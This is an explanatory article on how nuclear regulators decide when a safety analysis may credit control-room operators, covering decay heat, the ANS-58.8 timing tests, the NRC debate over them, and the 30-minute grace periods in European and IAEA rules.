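# Nuclear plant rules on operator action times and automatic grace periods

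## Safety analysis, decay heat and what it means to credit an operator

A nuclear power plant has automatic equipment that can shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling, and a control room crew, on shift day and night, who can do many of the same things by hand. Before a plant gets its licence, regulators decide largely by time which jobs the equipment must do and which can wait for the crew. Anything the plant needs urgently after an accident begins must happen automatically. The plant's safety may depend on the crew only after an initial period, called the grace period. This lasts 30 minutes under several sets of rules, and designers of some newer plants have extended it to 72 hours.

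People who design human oversight of AI systems face a similar question, because software can also act faster than anyone can check it. To understand the nuclear answer, readers need to know how a licence applicant analyses accidents and why a reactor stays dangerous after it shuts down.

### The accidents a plant must survive on paper

Anyone who wants to build or run a reactor has to submit a safety analysis, a calculation of how the plant behaves when things go wrong. Nobody can calculate every possible accident, so analysts work from a fixed list. *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSR-2/1), the design standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out how to draw up this list. It starts from "postulated initiating events", which include all foreseeable equipment failures, operating errors, and hazards such as fire and flood. Designers then sort the events into groups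 and pick sequences severe enough to cover the rest of each group. For example, if they show that the plant survives the worst pipe break of a given type, they don't have to analyze the smaller ones separately.

The result is a set of design-basis events, which are accidents and disturbances that the applicant must show the plant can withstand under conservative assumptions. To be conservative, the analyst assumes that some of the safety equipment fails in addition to the original fault, chooses pessimistic inputs, and must still show that temperatures, pressures and similar quantities stay within the design limits. In American applications, these calculations fill Chapter 15 of the Safety Analysis Report.

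The IAEA standard puts worse accidents, including those in which the core melts, in a separate category called "design extension conditions". For these, analysts may use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones in at least part of the work. The strict rules on operator timing mostly concern design-basis accidents. If the core is melting, the crew does whatever it can as soon as it can, and no grace period requires it to wait.

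### Counting on a person, or only letting one help

Suppose a cooling pipe breaks and emergency pumps start automatically, drawing on a tank that will run dry in an hour. If the applicant's calculation assumes that an operator switches the pumps to another water source before then, the applicant has credited that operator. Without the switch, the calculation ends with an overheated core. Now suppose the plant makes the switch automatically, and the crew may also start a spare pump to speed up the cooling. The spare pump might help a lot, but the calculation has to show that the core is cooled adequately without it, so nobody has to prove that the crew would start it in time.

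An early draft of the American industry standard on the subject named these cases. Bott and Haas quote its definitions in *Safety Related Operator Action*, a review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A "required" action is one that people must carry out by hand during a design-basis event for the safety systems to deliver their minimum acceptable performance. An "optional" action improves on that minimum. An "unplanned" action responds to an unforeseen event in which the safety systems fall short. The draft's time criteria covered only required actions, which correspond to what the field now calls credited operator actions.

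The distinction is hard to see from inside a plant. Bott and Haas found very few required actions in typical safety analyses. They could not be sure they had found them all, because many of the calculations stopped early in the accident and an action might have been required later. The plants' emergency procedures did not help much either, because some of the steps are there only to protect equipment from damage. An operator following a procedure has no particular reason to know which steps the licence depends on.

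But an applicant who credits an operator action has to justify it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which uses the term "claiming" where Americans say "crediting", expects the licensee to show that the action is feasible and sufficiently reliable. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, a licensee who cannot support a claim about operator performance should change the plant's design or operation so that the claim is no longer needed or can be proved.

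### Why the danger outlasts the chain reaction

Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, which is much of the reason the crew's response time matters. The heat comes from the fragments left by fission. A uranium nucleus has about 1.6 neutrons for every proton, while stable nuclei of middling weight need only 1.3 or 1.4, so when uranium splits, its fragments have too many neutrons. They shed the excess through a series of radioactive decays, which control rods cannot affect, and each decay releases energy into the fuel. Yoshida (2011), in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, counts about 800 kinds of fragment that contribute.

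*Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) puts this decay heat at 6 to 7% of reactor power, which is still 180 to 210 megawatts for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat.

How fast it fades matters more for operator timing than where it starts. Engineers have a well-known rough formula for this, the Way-Wigner approximation:

P/P0 = 0.0622 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

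Here P is the decay heat, P0 the power before shutdown, t the number of seconds since shutdown, and T the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The heat from the fragments of a single fission falls off roughly as the time since that fission to the power −1.2. At any moment after shutdown, the most recent fissions are t seconds old and the oldest are t + T seconds old. Integrating between those two ages adds up the heat from all the fissions and gives the difference in the brackets.

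For a core that has run steadily for two years the formula gives these values:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from a 3,000-megawatt reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.2% | 37 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 31 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 megawatts |
| 3 days | 0.34% | 10 megawatts |

Decay heat drops steeply at first and then much more slowly. Between the first half hour and the third day, it falls by less than a factor of four.

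The formula agrees well with better methods over the period that matters here. Yoshida reports 6.5% immediately after shutdown and a tenth of that, 0.65%, after eight hours, when the formula gives 0.63%. Yoshida's figures come from the method that specialists now prefer, which adds up the decays of every kind of fragment. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* warns that this sort of formula is useful only for the first few days and overstates the heat after that, and that its constants differ by several percent from one source to another. Argonne also checked the papers by Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner that a standard handbook cites for the formula, and could not find it in either. Some published figures are higher. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) issued estimates for the Japanese reactors during the Fukushima accident, and its *Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines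 Kernreaktors* (2011) gives 0.65% at about 29 hours, when the full formula gives 0.44%. The KIT figures match the formula without the second term in the brackets, which treats the reactor as if it had been running forever and so errs on the safe side by overstating the heat.

If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel warms up. Above about 1,200 °C, its zirconium alloy cladding starts to oxidise rapidly. The cladding melts at around 1,850 °C and the fuel itself between 2,400 and 2,860 °C, according to KIT. The reactors at Fukushima shut down properly when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then cut off the electricity that the cooling depended on. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown* (2013) attributes the accident to the resulting failure to remove decay heat.

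Integrating the formula over time shows how much more heat a plant must remove during a longer grace period. In the first half hour after shutdown, a reactor releases decay heat equal to about 28 seconds of full-power output. Over three days, the total is equal to about 20 minutes of full-power output, roughly 43 times as much. For the 3,000-megawatt reactor, absorbing this heat by boiling water would take roughly 37 tonnes of water for the half hour and 1,600 tonnes for the three days. To give the crew more time, a designer must provide the extra capacity through tanks, pools or equipment that keeps running unattended.

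### Time available and time required

Whether an applicant may credit an operator comes down to comparing two lengths of time. The time available runs from the first indication to the operator until the last moment at which action still prevents the plant from passing a limit. The time required is what a crew needs to detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out. An example with invented numbers, for a cooling system that someone has to start by hand:

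| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A fault creates the need for cooling |
| 1 | An alarm alerts the crew |
| 16 | The crew has worked out what is wrong and what to do |
| 22 | The crew has started the system |
| 45 | Last moment at which the system can start and still work in time |
| 50 | Without cooling, the plant passes a safety limit |

The time available is 44 minutes, from the alarm to minute 45. The time required is 21 minutes, from the alarm to minute 22, which leaves a margin of 23 minutes. Where a 30-minute grace period applies, the analyst must assume that the crew starts its six minutes of hands-on work at minute 31, however quickly it reached a diagnosis, and the margin falls to eight minutes.

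The time available ends at minute 45 because pumps and valves take time to act. According to Bott and Haas, the designer starts from the moment when the cooling must have taken effect, then subtracts the time the equipment needs and the time the operator needs to work the controls. The result is the latest point at which the operator can begin.

The time available and the time required are estimated from different kinds of evidence, which causes much of the difficulty in the field. Engineers calculate the time available by modelling the fault and the plant's response to it. Decay heat affects this result because a core that produces less heat takes longer to boil its water away. For the time required, ONR lists task analysis (breaking the job into steps and estimating how long each takes), simulation and observation. Physics constrains the time available quite tightly, but the time required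 depends on how a particular group of people behaves in an emergency that few of them will ever have experienced. ONR reminds its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on how well operators perform. Training, procedures and the layout of the controls also matter.

### The basic division in SSR-2/1

Three paragraphs of the IAEA design standard state the principle behind the timing rules. Under paragraph 5.11, the design must include automatic actuation of the safety systems for faults that need "prompt and reliable action", so that the accident cannot progress to something worse. Under paragraph 5.12, where prompt action is unnecessary, the designer may rely on operators to start systems by hand or take other action, provided that the interval between detecting the fault and the required action is "sufficiently long" and that there are adequate procedures. Paragraph 5.13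 also requires instruments good enough for operators to diagnose the state of the plant and controls good enough to bring it to a stable, long-term shutdown.

Paragraph 5.12 also requires an assessment of how an operator could make things worse by operating equipment incorrectly or misdiagnosing the fault. The American draft that Bott and Haas reviewed, however, set times only for completing an action correctly and left out the consequences of a wrong one to keep the problem tractable.

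The three paragraphs give automatic systems priority over people. Just before them, in paragraph 5.8, the IAEA ranks the ways a plant may respond to a fault. The best is for the plant's own physical characteristics to make the fault harmless. Next come passive features and systems that are already running, then safety systems that have to start up, and last, people following procedures. The designer goes down the list only as far as necessary.

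The paragraphs do not define "prompt" or give a figure for "sufficiently long", which could mean ten minutes or ten hours. Regulators and standards committees have had to set the times themselves, either by fixing one period for every accident or by calculating a minimum for each action.

### Who sets the rules, and which of them bind

IAEA safety standards bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists, according to the front matter of *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. Otherwise, regulating safety is a national responsibility, and each state decides how to apply the standards to plants built before them. "Shall" marks a requirement, such as those in SSR-2/1, and "should" marks a recommendation in a safety guide, but "shall" has less legal force here than the word suggests. In practice, the requirements have more influence than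 their formal status implies. Training material from the IAEA (2024) notes that several countries use SSR-2/1 as a reference for their licensing regulations, and that some have adopted it as national regulation.

In Britain, the binding rules are the conditions attached to each site's licence. One condition forbids operating a plant without "suitable and sufficient" safety mechanisms in good working order, but it gives no times. Those appear in ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which are guidance for inspectors on what counts as suitable. ONR treats the IAEA standards as relevant good practice, along with the reference levels published by WENRA, the association of Western European regulators. A licensee must justify any departure from good practice, and the expectation to follow it is much stronger for a new design than for an existing plant.

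In the United States, the regulations that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations are legally binding on its licensees. The NRC's regulatory guides describe methods that its staff will accept, but they are not law, and a licensee may propose another method. Committees of engineers write industry standards under bodies such as the American Nuclear Society. The committee behind the draft that Bott and Haas examined had members from utilities, reactor vendors, engineering firms and the NRC itself. A standard becomes binding only when a regulator writes it into a rule or a licensee commits to following it.

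## Calculating a minimum time for each action: the American standard ANS-58.8

By the 1970s, American designers and regulators often assumed that no required safety action could depend on an operator during the first ten minutes of an accident. People in the industry called this the "ten-minute rule". Bott and Haas looked into the rule at Oak Ridge in 1979 and found that nobody had written it down or given a basis for the number. Designers and regulators frequently used other times too, so a company designing a plant had to argue for its assumptions about operators case by case.

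The American Nuclear Society (ANS) set out to replace the rule with a calculation. Its standard began as a draft called N660 and became ANS-58.8 in 1984. The minimum time it gives for each credited operator action depends on the class of accident and how many controls the operator has to work. Engineers agreed more easily on the method than on the numbers.

### The argument over N660

The first draft, in 1973, applied the ten-minute rule to all accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors before the NRC, voted against it in April 1974. The commission favored more automation and suggested much longer margins, such as an hour. A great deal of money was at stake, because a strict standard could change future designs and might even force owners to modify plants already running.

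The chairman of the writing group then rewrote most of the draft. In February 1975 the committee overseeing the group approved the fourth version, though with many negative comments. After more revisions, ANS released it for trial use in November 1976. This version divided accidents into three classes and set a minimum time for each between the alarm and the start of the operator's action. The minimum was 10 minutes for the mildest and most common class and 20 minutes for the other two. The rarest and most severe class included the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break drains water from the reactor.

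According to Bott and Haas, the group wanted the margin to grow as accidents became more severe, rarer and less familiar to the operator. Operators need the time to get over the initial stress, diagnose the event and plan a response. They also have to check that the automatic systems have worked and manually start any that have not.

The group knew it had no data to justify 10 or 20 minutes. It published the figures anyway because designers needed a consistent basis. By 1979 it was proposing to keep the framework and fill in the values only after research had produced some evidence for them.

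Oak Ridge spent several years on that research. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the program's final report (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, March 1984), proposed a different method, a computer simulation of an operator who detects a disturbance, interprets it, works the equipment and sometimes has to recover from a mistake. The simulation produces a probability distribution of completion times for an action, whereas N660 gives a single minimum. A regulator could use the distribution to estimate how often a crew would finish too late, which is not possible with a table of minimum times. But each new action would need its own task analysis and computer run.

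ANS kept the table in *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, published in September 1984. A later General Electric conference paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, describes the standard's contents as simple timing requirements for preliminary design, when designers have to choose between manual and automatic controls but have no finished control room in which to test operators.

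### The two time tests

As Bott and Haas describe it, the draft built two tests into the backward calculation from the previous section:

1. Find the time by which the protective function must be complete.
2. Subtract the delay in the equipment and the process.
3. Subtract the minimum time for the operator to carry out the action. The standard calls this requirement time test 2, although the designer applies it first.
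4. The result is the latest moment at which the operator can begin. Time test 1 requires the interval between the alarm and this moment to be at least the minimum diagnosis time.

If the action fails time test 1, the designer may not rely on an operator for it and must either automate it or change the system until the intervals fit.

*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the minimum times from the 1994 edition as follows, where n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch or opening a valve. The last column is the sum of the two minimums.

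| Class of event | Expected frequency at one reactor | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Earliest completion after the alarm (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate frequency | At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 6 + n |
| Infrequent | Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 13 + n |
| Limiting fault | Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 5 + n | 25 + n |

Compared with the trial values of 1976, the diagnosis times are half as long for the first two classes and the same for the third. They are more lenient than the old ten-minute rule when the event is common, and twice as strict for the worst events. The minimum time for a limiting fault that needs five manipulations is exactly 30 minutes, which includes the time to finish the work. Several other countries have a fixed grace period of the same length, but operators may begin work only after it ends.

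These times are minimums for the designer to build into the plant. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) warns against using them to set action times in procedures or training. An operator who understands the problem after three minutes should act then, but the safety analysis can't rely on a response that early.

### A case that passes and a case that fails

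The tests can be applied to the cooling system in the previous section's invented example. An alarm sounds one minute after the fault, the equipment needs five minutes to take effect, and without cooling the plant passes a limit at minute 50. If the fault is a limiting fault and starting the system takes three manipulations (opening a suction valve, opening a discharge valve and starting a pump), the minimum action time is 5 + 3 = 8 minutes. The second case is the same except that the plant heats up faster and reaches the limit at minute 30.

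| Step | Slower plant | Faster plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plant passes the limit | Minute 50 | Minute 30 |
| Subtract 5 minutes for the equipment | Minute 45 | Minute 25 |
| Subtract 8 minutes for the action | Minute 37 | Minute 17 |
| Time left for diagnosis, counted from the alarm at minute 1 | 36 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Minimum diagnosis time | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Result | Passes with 16 minutes to spare | Fails by 4 minutes |

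The designer of the faster plant could automate the system. A bigger water supply that delayed the limit by five minutes would also be enough. Replacing the three manipulations with a single button would help less, because it would save only two minutes.

The crew in the original example took 15 minutes to diagnose the fault and six to start the system. In the faster plant, that crew would have cooling in effect at minute 27, three minutes before the limit. The designer still couldn't take credit for the crew's action, because the minimum time has to cover slower crews too.

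The result also depends heavily on the class of the event. If analysts expected this fault once in 50 years instead of once in 500, they would class it as infrequent. The action time would fall to six minutes and the diagnosis time to ten. The faster plant would then pass with eight minutes to spare, although neither the plant nor its crew had changed. This is partly reasonable, because operators should recognize a common event more quickly, but an uncertain frequency estimate close to a boundary can decide whether a company has to buy automatic equipment.

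### What counts as a manipulation, and when the clock starts

The arithmetic is easy, but two of its inputs are debatable. In 2008 an industry group wrote a white paper on crediting operator actions when a common-cause failure, such as a software error, disables the automatic protection during an accident. The group wanted to use the ANS method, and NRC staff commented on the draft line by line (NRC, 2008).

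The white paper pointed out that the standard allows at least one minute for each "discrete manipulation" without clearly defining the term. It proposed counting manipulations by the layout of the controls. Opening two valves and starting a pump would count as one manipulation if all three controls were on the same touch screen or in one well-defined section of a panel, but as three if the operator had to move between screens or sections.

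They went much further on diagnosis. They argued that if at least two separate alarms signaled the problem and training taught a single response to them, the crew would hardly need to diagnose anything, and the diagnosis time could shrink to that of a manipulation, about one minute. They could argue for realistic assumptions here because an accident combined with a common-cause failure is outside the design basis. The NRC staff replied that this was not realistic, because an accident combined with a failure of the protection software would set off a cascade of alarms and delay the crew. For a limiting fault, the proposal would have removed about 19 of the 20 minutes of diagnosis time, so the whole result could depend on whether a reviewer believed the alarms would be clear.

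The staff also repeatedly asked when the timing started. The white paper listed manual actions that the NRC had already approved at existing plants in "less than 15 minutes" or "less than 30 minutes", and the reviewers wrote notes next to these figures asking what they were measured from. In the ANS method, diagnosis begins with the first indication to the operator. If an accident gives no indication for ten minutes, those ten minutes reduce the time left to protect the plant but do not count toward the operator's minimum time.

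The list shows how much American practice varies from one action to another. One approved action is to trip the main coolant pumps by hand within 15 minutes when the cooling water gets too close to boiling. If emergency cooling starts by mistake at full power, the crew may have less than ten minutes to stop it before the system overfills and a safety valve sticks open. The white paper also adopts the ANS-58.8 condition that the crew should be able to perform a credited action in the control room if the plant needs it within 30 minutes.

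### One wrong move must not be enough

An operator who has enough time can still take the wrong action. The draft that Bott and Haas reviewed did not address wrong actions, but the 1984 edition does. As quoted in NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), it allows a designer to assign a safety action to an operator only where "a single operator error of one manipulation" would not take the plant beyond its design requirements.

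Suppose an operator has 40 minutes to start a backup pump, but the button next to its start button stops the only pump still running, and the core would overheat before anyone could restart that pump. The action easily passes both time tests but fails the single-error condition. The designer could fit an interlock that blocks the wrong button, add another pump, or change the plant so that the crew has time to notice and correct the mistake. Analysts already assume that a piece of safety equipment fails during the accident, and this condition requires them to allow for an operator error as well.

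However, it covers only a slip. A crew that mistakes one accident for another may perfectly carry out a whole series of manipulations that are wrong for the actual accident. The IAEA goes further by requiring an assessment of misdiagnosis.

The same worry came up at a March 2000 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that reviews the NRC staff's work. Graham Wallis, a member, asked why the discussion was all about time and so little about operators doing the wrong thing. Jay Persensky of the NRC staff answered that the times were always meant to be for doing the job correctly. Wallis suggested an automatic backup that would act if the crew had not acted by a certain point. Another member, John Sieber, thought that automating second and third layers of backup would make plants very complex, and that somebody would still have to understand the backups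 well enough to step in when one interfered with the recovery.

### Thirty minutes or seven: a broken pipe in Korea

Lee and colleagues at the Korean plant designer KEPCO E&C compared the standard's minimums with the times in safety analyses. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries a small stream of water out of the reactor's cooling system for cleaning. Operators end the accident by closing off the leak.

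The analyses for six Korean reactors assume that operators take no action for 30 minutes. For their American reference design, Combustion Engineering's System 80, the NRC accepts credit for operator action after 10 minutes. The Korean analyses classify the break as a moderate-frequency event, while the American analysis classifies it as infrequent. ANS-58.8 requires a shorter time for more frequent events, so the Korean time should be the shorter of the two.

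For a single manipulation, the standard gives a minimum of 7 minutes for a moderate-frequency event, 14 for an infrequent one and 26 for a limiting fault. Lee and colleagues conclude that assuming 30 minutes is too conservative for the more common events. This assumption reduces the margin to the acceptance limits, because every extra minute of leakage makes the calculated accident worse.

The comparison slightly overstates the gap. The paper describes 7, 14 and 26 minutes as times when the operator's action could start, but each figure includes the time to carry the action out, whereas the Korean 30 minutes and the American 10 are starting times. The comparable figures from the standard are its diagnosis times of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, counted from the alarm. The one for an infrequent event matches the time the NRC accepted for System 80. Lee and colleagues do not recommend the shorter times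 for operating plants. They say someone would first have to verify that the standard suits those plants, and that the alarm procedures would need clearer steps.

They also state that the NRC accepts the standard for this purpose, but they support this only with a 1996 report, *Codes and Standards and Other Guidance Cited in Regulatory Documents*. A citation in a regulatory document is weaker than an endorsement, and NRC records from those years show that the agency's advisers opposed endorsing ANS-58.8.

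### Why the NRC's advisers opposed the numbers

The NRC had its own reason to want a time criterion. In 1978 it opened a generic safety issue, a safety question that affects many plants, on whether operators were doing jobs that ought to be automatic. NRC's *Item B-17* gives a rough 1982 estimate of what a criterion might achieve. The staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts during the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. They also assumed that a criterion would lead plants to automate half of the early manual actions and a fifth of the later ones. They estimated the total cost for 143 plants at $72 million, or about $500,000 each. The issue received a medium priority, but the staff conceded that a more careful analysis could raise or lower the score by a factor of 10 to 100.

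In 1995 the NRC staff proposed endorsing the 1994 edition of ANS-58.8 in a regulatory guide. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) refused to support this. In *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995), a letter to the NRC's executive director, the committee found "no technical basis" for the minimum times. The staff had compared them with results from simulator exercises, but the committee did not think the comparison showed that the times were conservative enough. Three members added that some of these experiments had no outside review and that the staff had never had access to the data.

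This is a serious objection to a table of minimum times, because each minimum has to be long enough for nearly all crews. It is encouraging if most crews in a simulator finish within the standard's times, but nobody can judge whether nearly all crews would without seeing how the slow ones performed. Lee and colleagues report that the values are 95% probability estimates based on pooled data from several plants. That would be a reasonable level to choose, but outsiders could not check whether the values met it because the data were proprietary.

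NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996) announced a new draft that endorsed the same edition, listed the committee's objections and asked the public to comment on both. In 2000 the staff gave up on endorsing the standard and proposed to close the safety issue without it. Persensky told the committee that nobody was sure who had first suggested ANS-58.8 as the solution, which had seemed suitable partly because of its title.

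The staff now argued that changes prompted by the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had already dealt with the problem. Every plant now had its own simulator, and operators had to pass examinations on it to get and keep their licences. If a plant needed an action faster than people could perform it, the crews would fail the examinations and the owner would have to change something. The NRC had also required larger crews and better emergency procedures. ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) accepted this argument, and the NRC closed the issue with no new requirements. But the committee had heard that the staff might still endorse the standard for licensees who wanted to replace automatic equipment with manual actions, and it asked to review the staff's evaluation first.

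At the meeting, Persensky thought the important part of the standard was the way it breaks a response into a timeline. Dana Powers, the committee's chairman, agreed that this was a good framework but said the data had been old in 1995 and had "not gotten younger since". Mario Bonaca, another member, expected plants to keep using the numbers whatever the committee decided, because they had to make decisions about actions with a limit of five or eight minutes and had little else to base them on. The NRC was in a similar position. According to its 1997 notice, it had relied on the 1984 edition as guidance when it evaluated changes involving operator actions, but allowed licensees to justify other times through their own analysis of human performance.

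### The 2019 edition

Despite the committee's objections, ANS left the 1994 edition in place for 25 years, reaffirming it in 2001, 2008 and 2017, according to the front matter of ANS (1994). Its replacement, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), has a broader purpose and drops the word "design" from the title.

The 1994 edition applied to design-basis events that trip the reactor automatically, and was used mainly to decide whether an action could be manual. The new edition covers time-limited manual actions that arise from design-basis events or from any other part of the plant's licensing basis, the commitments on which its licence is based. It gives criteria and methods for identifying these actions, calculating their time requirements, validating and tracking them, and documenting the results.

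Tracking matters because the time available for an action and the time required to do it can both change long after the design is finished. Raising a plant's power makes its water boil away sooner, which leaves less time to act. The action itself takes longer if the owner moves a control or adds a step to a procedure. A calculation from the 1990s would not reflect these changes unless someone kept a list of the actions and rechecked them. Validation also partly answers the committee's complaint, because a plant that times its own crews relies less on proprietary data from other people's simulators.

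The published scope of the 2019 edition does not mention any number of minutes, so it does not show whether that edition keeps the diagnosis times of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Anyone who quotes those times should attribute them to the 1994 edition. ANS's chart of its standards lists the 2019 edition as reaffirmed on 4 October 2024.

The NRC's entry on the old safety issue, last updated in March 2026, mentions no endorsement of any edition of the standard, though an entry on a closed issue might not include a later endorsement. A licensee can still use the ANS method to organize its case, but the committee's 1995 objection applies to anyone who offers the times in the 1994 edition as sufficient evidence by themselves.

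## The fixed 30-minute grace period in British, European and IAEA rules

An engineer who uses ANS-58.8 has to classify the event and count the manipulations, and a reviewer can dispute both. European rules mostly avoid these arguments by setting one grace period for all design-basis events, usually 30 minutes. The same period applies to a small leak that might happen every few years and to the worst pipe break the plant has to withstand.

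### One number in several rulebooks

In Britain the grace period comes from two of the Safety Assessment Principles. Under ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically for "fast-acting faults", typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes, and no human intervention should then be necessary. Under ESS.9, if people eventually have to support a safety system, ONR expects the licensee to demonstrate that the system can run unaided for long enough beforehand. Paragraph 405, which supports ESS.9, gives this period as "approximately 30 minutes".

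A licensee meets these principles largely by making its equipment big enough. ONR gives the example of a cooling system with enough water that nobody has to start anything by hand early in the accident. By the decay heat formula given earlier, a 3,000-megawatt reactor boils off about 16 tonnes of water in the first ten minutes after shutdown and 37 tonnes in the first 30, so a designer working to the old American ten-minute rule could have provided less than half as much water.

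WENRA (2021) uses the same figure in its reference levels for existing reactors. Level E9.3 calls for automatic or passive safety functions, so that "operator action is not necessary within 30 minutes of the initiating event" (the original fault). A design may still require earlier action if the licensee can justify it, but the crew must then have clear written procedures and regularly practise them on a full-scope simulator, a training control room that can also simulate accidents.

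The German rule is a single clause in the *Sicherheitsanforderungen an Kernkraftwerke* (2022), the environment ministry's (BMUV) safety requirements for nuclear power plants. In accident analysis, applicants may not credit manually triggered protective actions in the first 30 minutes, but the clause qualifies this with "grundsätzlich" (in principle), which leaves room for exceptions. The clause appears in a list of design principles for reliable safety equipment, along with redundancy and physical separation.

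The IAEA's safety guide on deterministic safety analysis, SSG-2, is less definite. It recommends that analysts give no credit for operator action until after "a conservatively specified time", which the applicant should justify and validate for the particular reactor design. It gives 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 minutes for field actions out in the plant as examples of what the minimum "may be". ONR overstates this passage by describing it as requiring at least 30 minutes for control room staff.

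Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, also leaves the number to the applicant. Paragraph 413 of STUK's *Deterministic Safety Analyses for a Nuclear Power Plant* requires "sufficiently long" times for operators to consider the situation and to act, and the applicant must justify both. For rare external events, however, STUK's *Guide YVL B.1* (2019) requires that reactor cooling not depend on anyone using a vehicle on the site during the first eight hours.

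Power companies assess vendors' reactor designs against their own rules, the European Utility Requirements, or EUR (2020). These require a plant to meet its limits on radioactive releases with no action in the control room for 30 minutes and no action elsewhere for an hour. The requirement covers accidents in general, including some outside the design basis.

| Rule | Control room action | Action out in the plant | Clock starts at |
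|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | About 30 minutes | No separate figure | Indication to the operator |
| WENRA | 30 minutes | No separate figure | Initiating event |
| EUR | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | First significant signal |
| BMUV | 30 minutes, in principle | No separate figure | Not stated in the clause |
| IAEA | 30 minutes, as an example | 60 minutes, as an example | Not stated in the paragraph |
| STUK | "Sufficiently long" | "Sufficiently long" | Not stated in the paragraph |

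### From T0 to T4

ONR sets out the whole response as a timeline with seven labelled points. The table below applies this timeline to the invented cooling system from the earlier sections, which the crew needs six minutes to start once it knows what to do. The crew takes 15 minutes to work that out in one case and 35 minutes in the other.

| Point | Meaning | Quick diagnosis (minute) | Slow diagnosis (minute) |
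|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | The operator gets an alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Tp | The crew has diagnosed the fault and is ready to act | 16 | 36 |
| T2 | Earliest moment at which the analyst may assume the crew starts work | 31 | 36 |
| Tc | The crew has finished the work | 37 | 42 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the system can start and still work in time | 45 | 45 |
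| T4 | The plant is safe and stable, if the system started at T3 | 50 | 50 |

T2 is 30 minutes after the alarm or the moment the crew is ready, whichever is later:

T2 = max(T1 + 30, Tp)

The action passes if the crew finishes (Tc) before the last useful moment (T3). Both cases pass, with eight minutes to spare after the quick diagnosis and three after the slow one.

The slow crew needs 20 minutes more than the quick crew but loses only five minutes of final margin, because the quick crew would have spent the other 15 waiting. ONR treats this waiting time, between Tp and T2, as a sign of how much caution the 30-minute rule adds. In the slow case, the rule adds none. If the slow crew needed another four minutes, it would finish at minute 46, which is too late. ONR recommends a sensitivity analysis to look for such cliff edges, where a foreseeable delay turns success into failure.

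The 30 minutes are therefore a minimum, and a licensee still has to estimate how long its own crew would take. ONR wants a conservative estimate that includes some time for orientation, when operators finish what they were doing and try to understand many alarms.

The analyst must also decide how well operators perform once they are allowed to act. STUK lets applicants assume that operators follow their procedures, but requires them to assess separately what operator errors could do. According to the IAEA, some countries let the analyst treat an operator error during the recovery as the single failure that a conservative analysis must include, where others would assume a broken pump or valve.

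### When the clock starts, and why it starts only once

The starting point matters most for faults that develop without an immediate alarm. Suppose a slow leak triggers no alarm for ten minutes, and everything else is the same as in the quick case. ONR counts from the alarm, so the crew may start at minute 40 and finishes at minute 46, one minute too late. The designer would have to change the plant so that it detects the leak earlier, slows the accident down or performs the action automatically. WENRA counts from the fault, so the crew, ready at minute 25, may start at minute 30 and finishes at minute 36, with nine minutes to spare.

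ONR's version is stricter and fits the purpose better, because operators cannot begin to diagnose a fault they don't know about. WENRA partly makes up for this by separately requiring that control room staff get enough time to understand the situation. A regulator could use that requirement to reject a design whose first alarm came at minute 28. In practice the two versions often give nearly the same answer because, as ONR notes, the fault and the alarm come at about the same time in many events. The utilities' "first significant signal" would probably also fall close to the alarm in most accidents.

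British documents are not entirely consistent about when the grace period starts. Paragraph 405 counts from the start of safety system initiation, but when analysts model the operators' response, an appendix to ONR's guide for inspectors counts from the indication.

The 30-minute grace period does not restart when something new happens later in the same accident. If the water tank for a running cooling system gets low at minute 90, the analyst doesn't have to assume another 30 minutes of inaction before somebody switches to a second tank. ONR's reason is that the rule covers the early part of an accident, when operators have to notice an unexpected event, work out what it is and engage with it. By minute 90 they have done that. The licensee still has to show that the operators have enough time for the later task.

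This reasoning is convincing when the later task follows from the original diagnosis, as it does with the tank. It is weaker if new information shows that the crew misdiagnosed the accident, because they then have to diagnose it again, possibly under more stress. ONR does not require a second grace period even then, so the protection depends on how well the licensee has analysed the later tasks.

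### Why 30 minutes?

ONR's guide describes the 30-minute period as "not based on a systematic analysis" of the time it takes to prepare a response. The result of such an analysis would vary with the event, the plant's design, how it is operated and how much support the operators have.

The IAEA and WENRA documents do not derive the 30-minute figure either, so it seems to rest mainly on agreement among regulators. Paragraph 405 refers to internationally accepted good practice, for which ONR cites the IAEA and WENRA. But the IAEA gives 30 minutes only as an example for applicants to justify, and WENRA explains why operators need time but not why they need 30 minutes.

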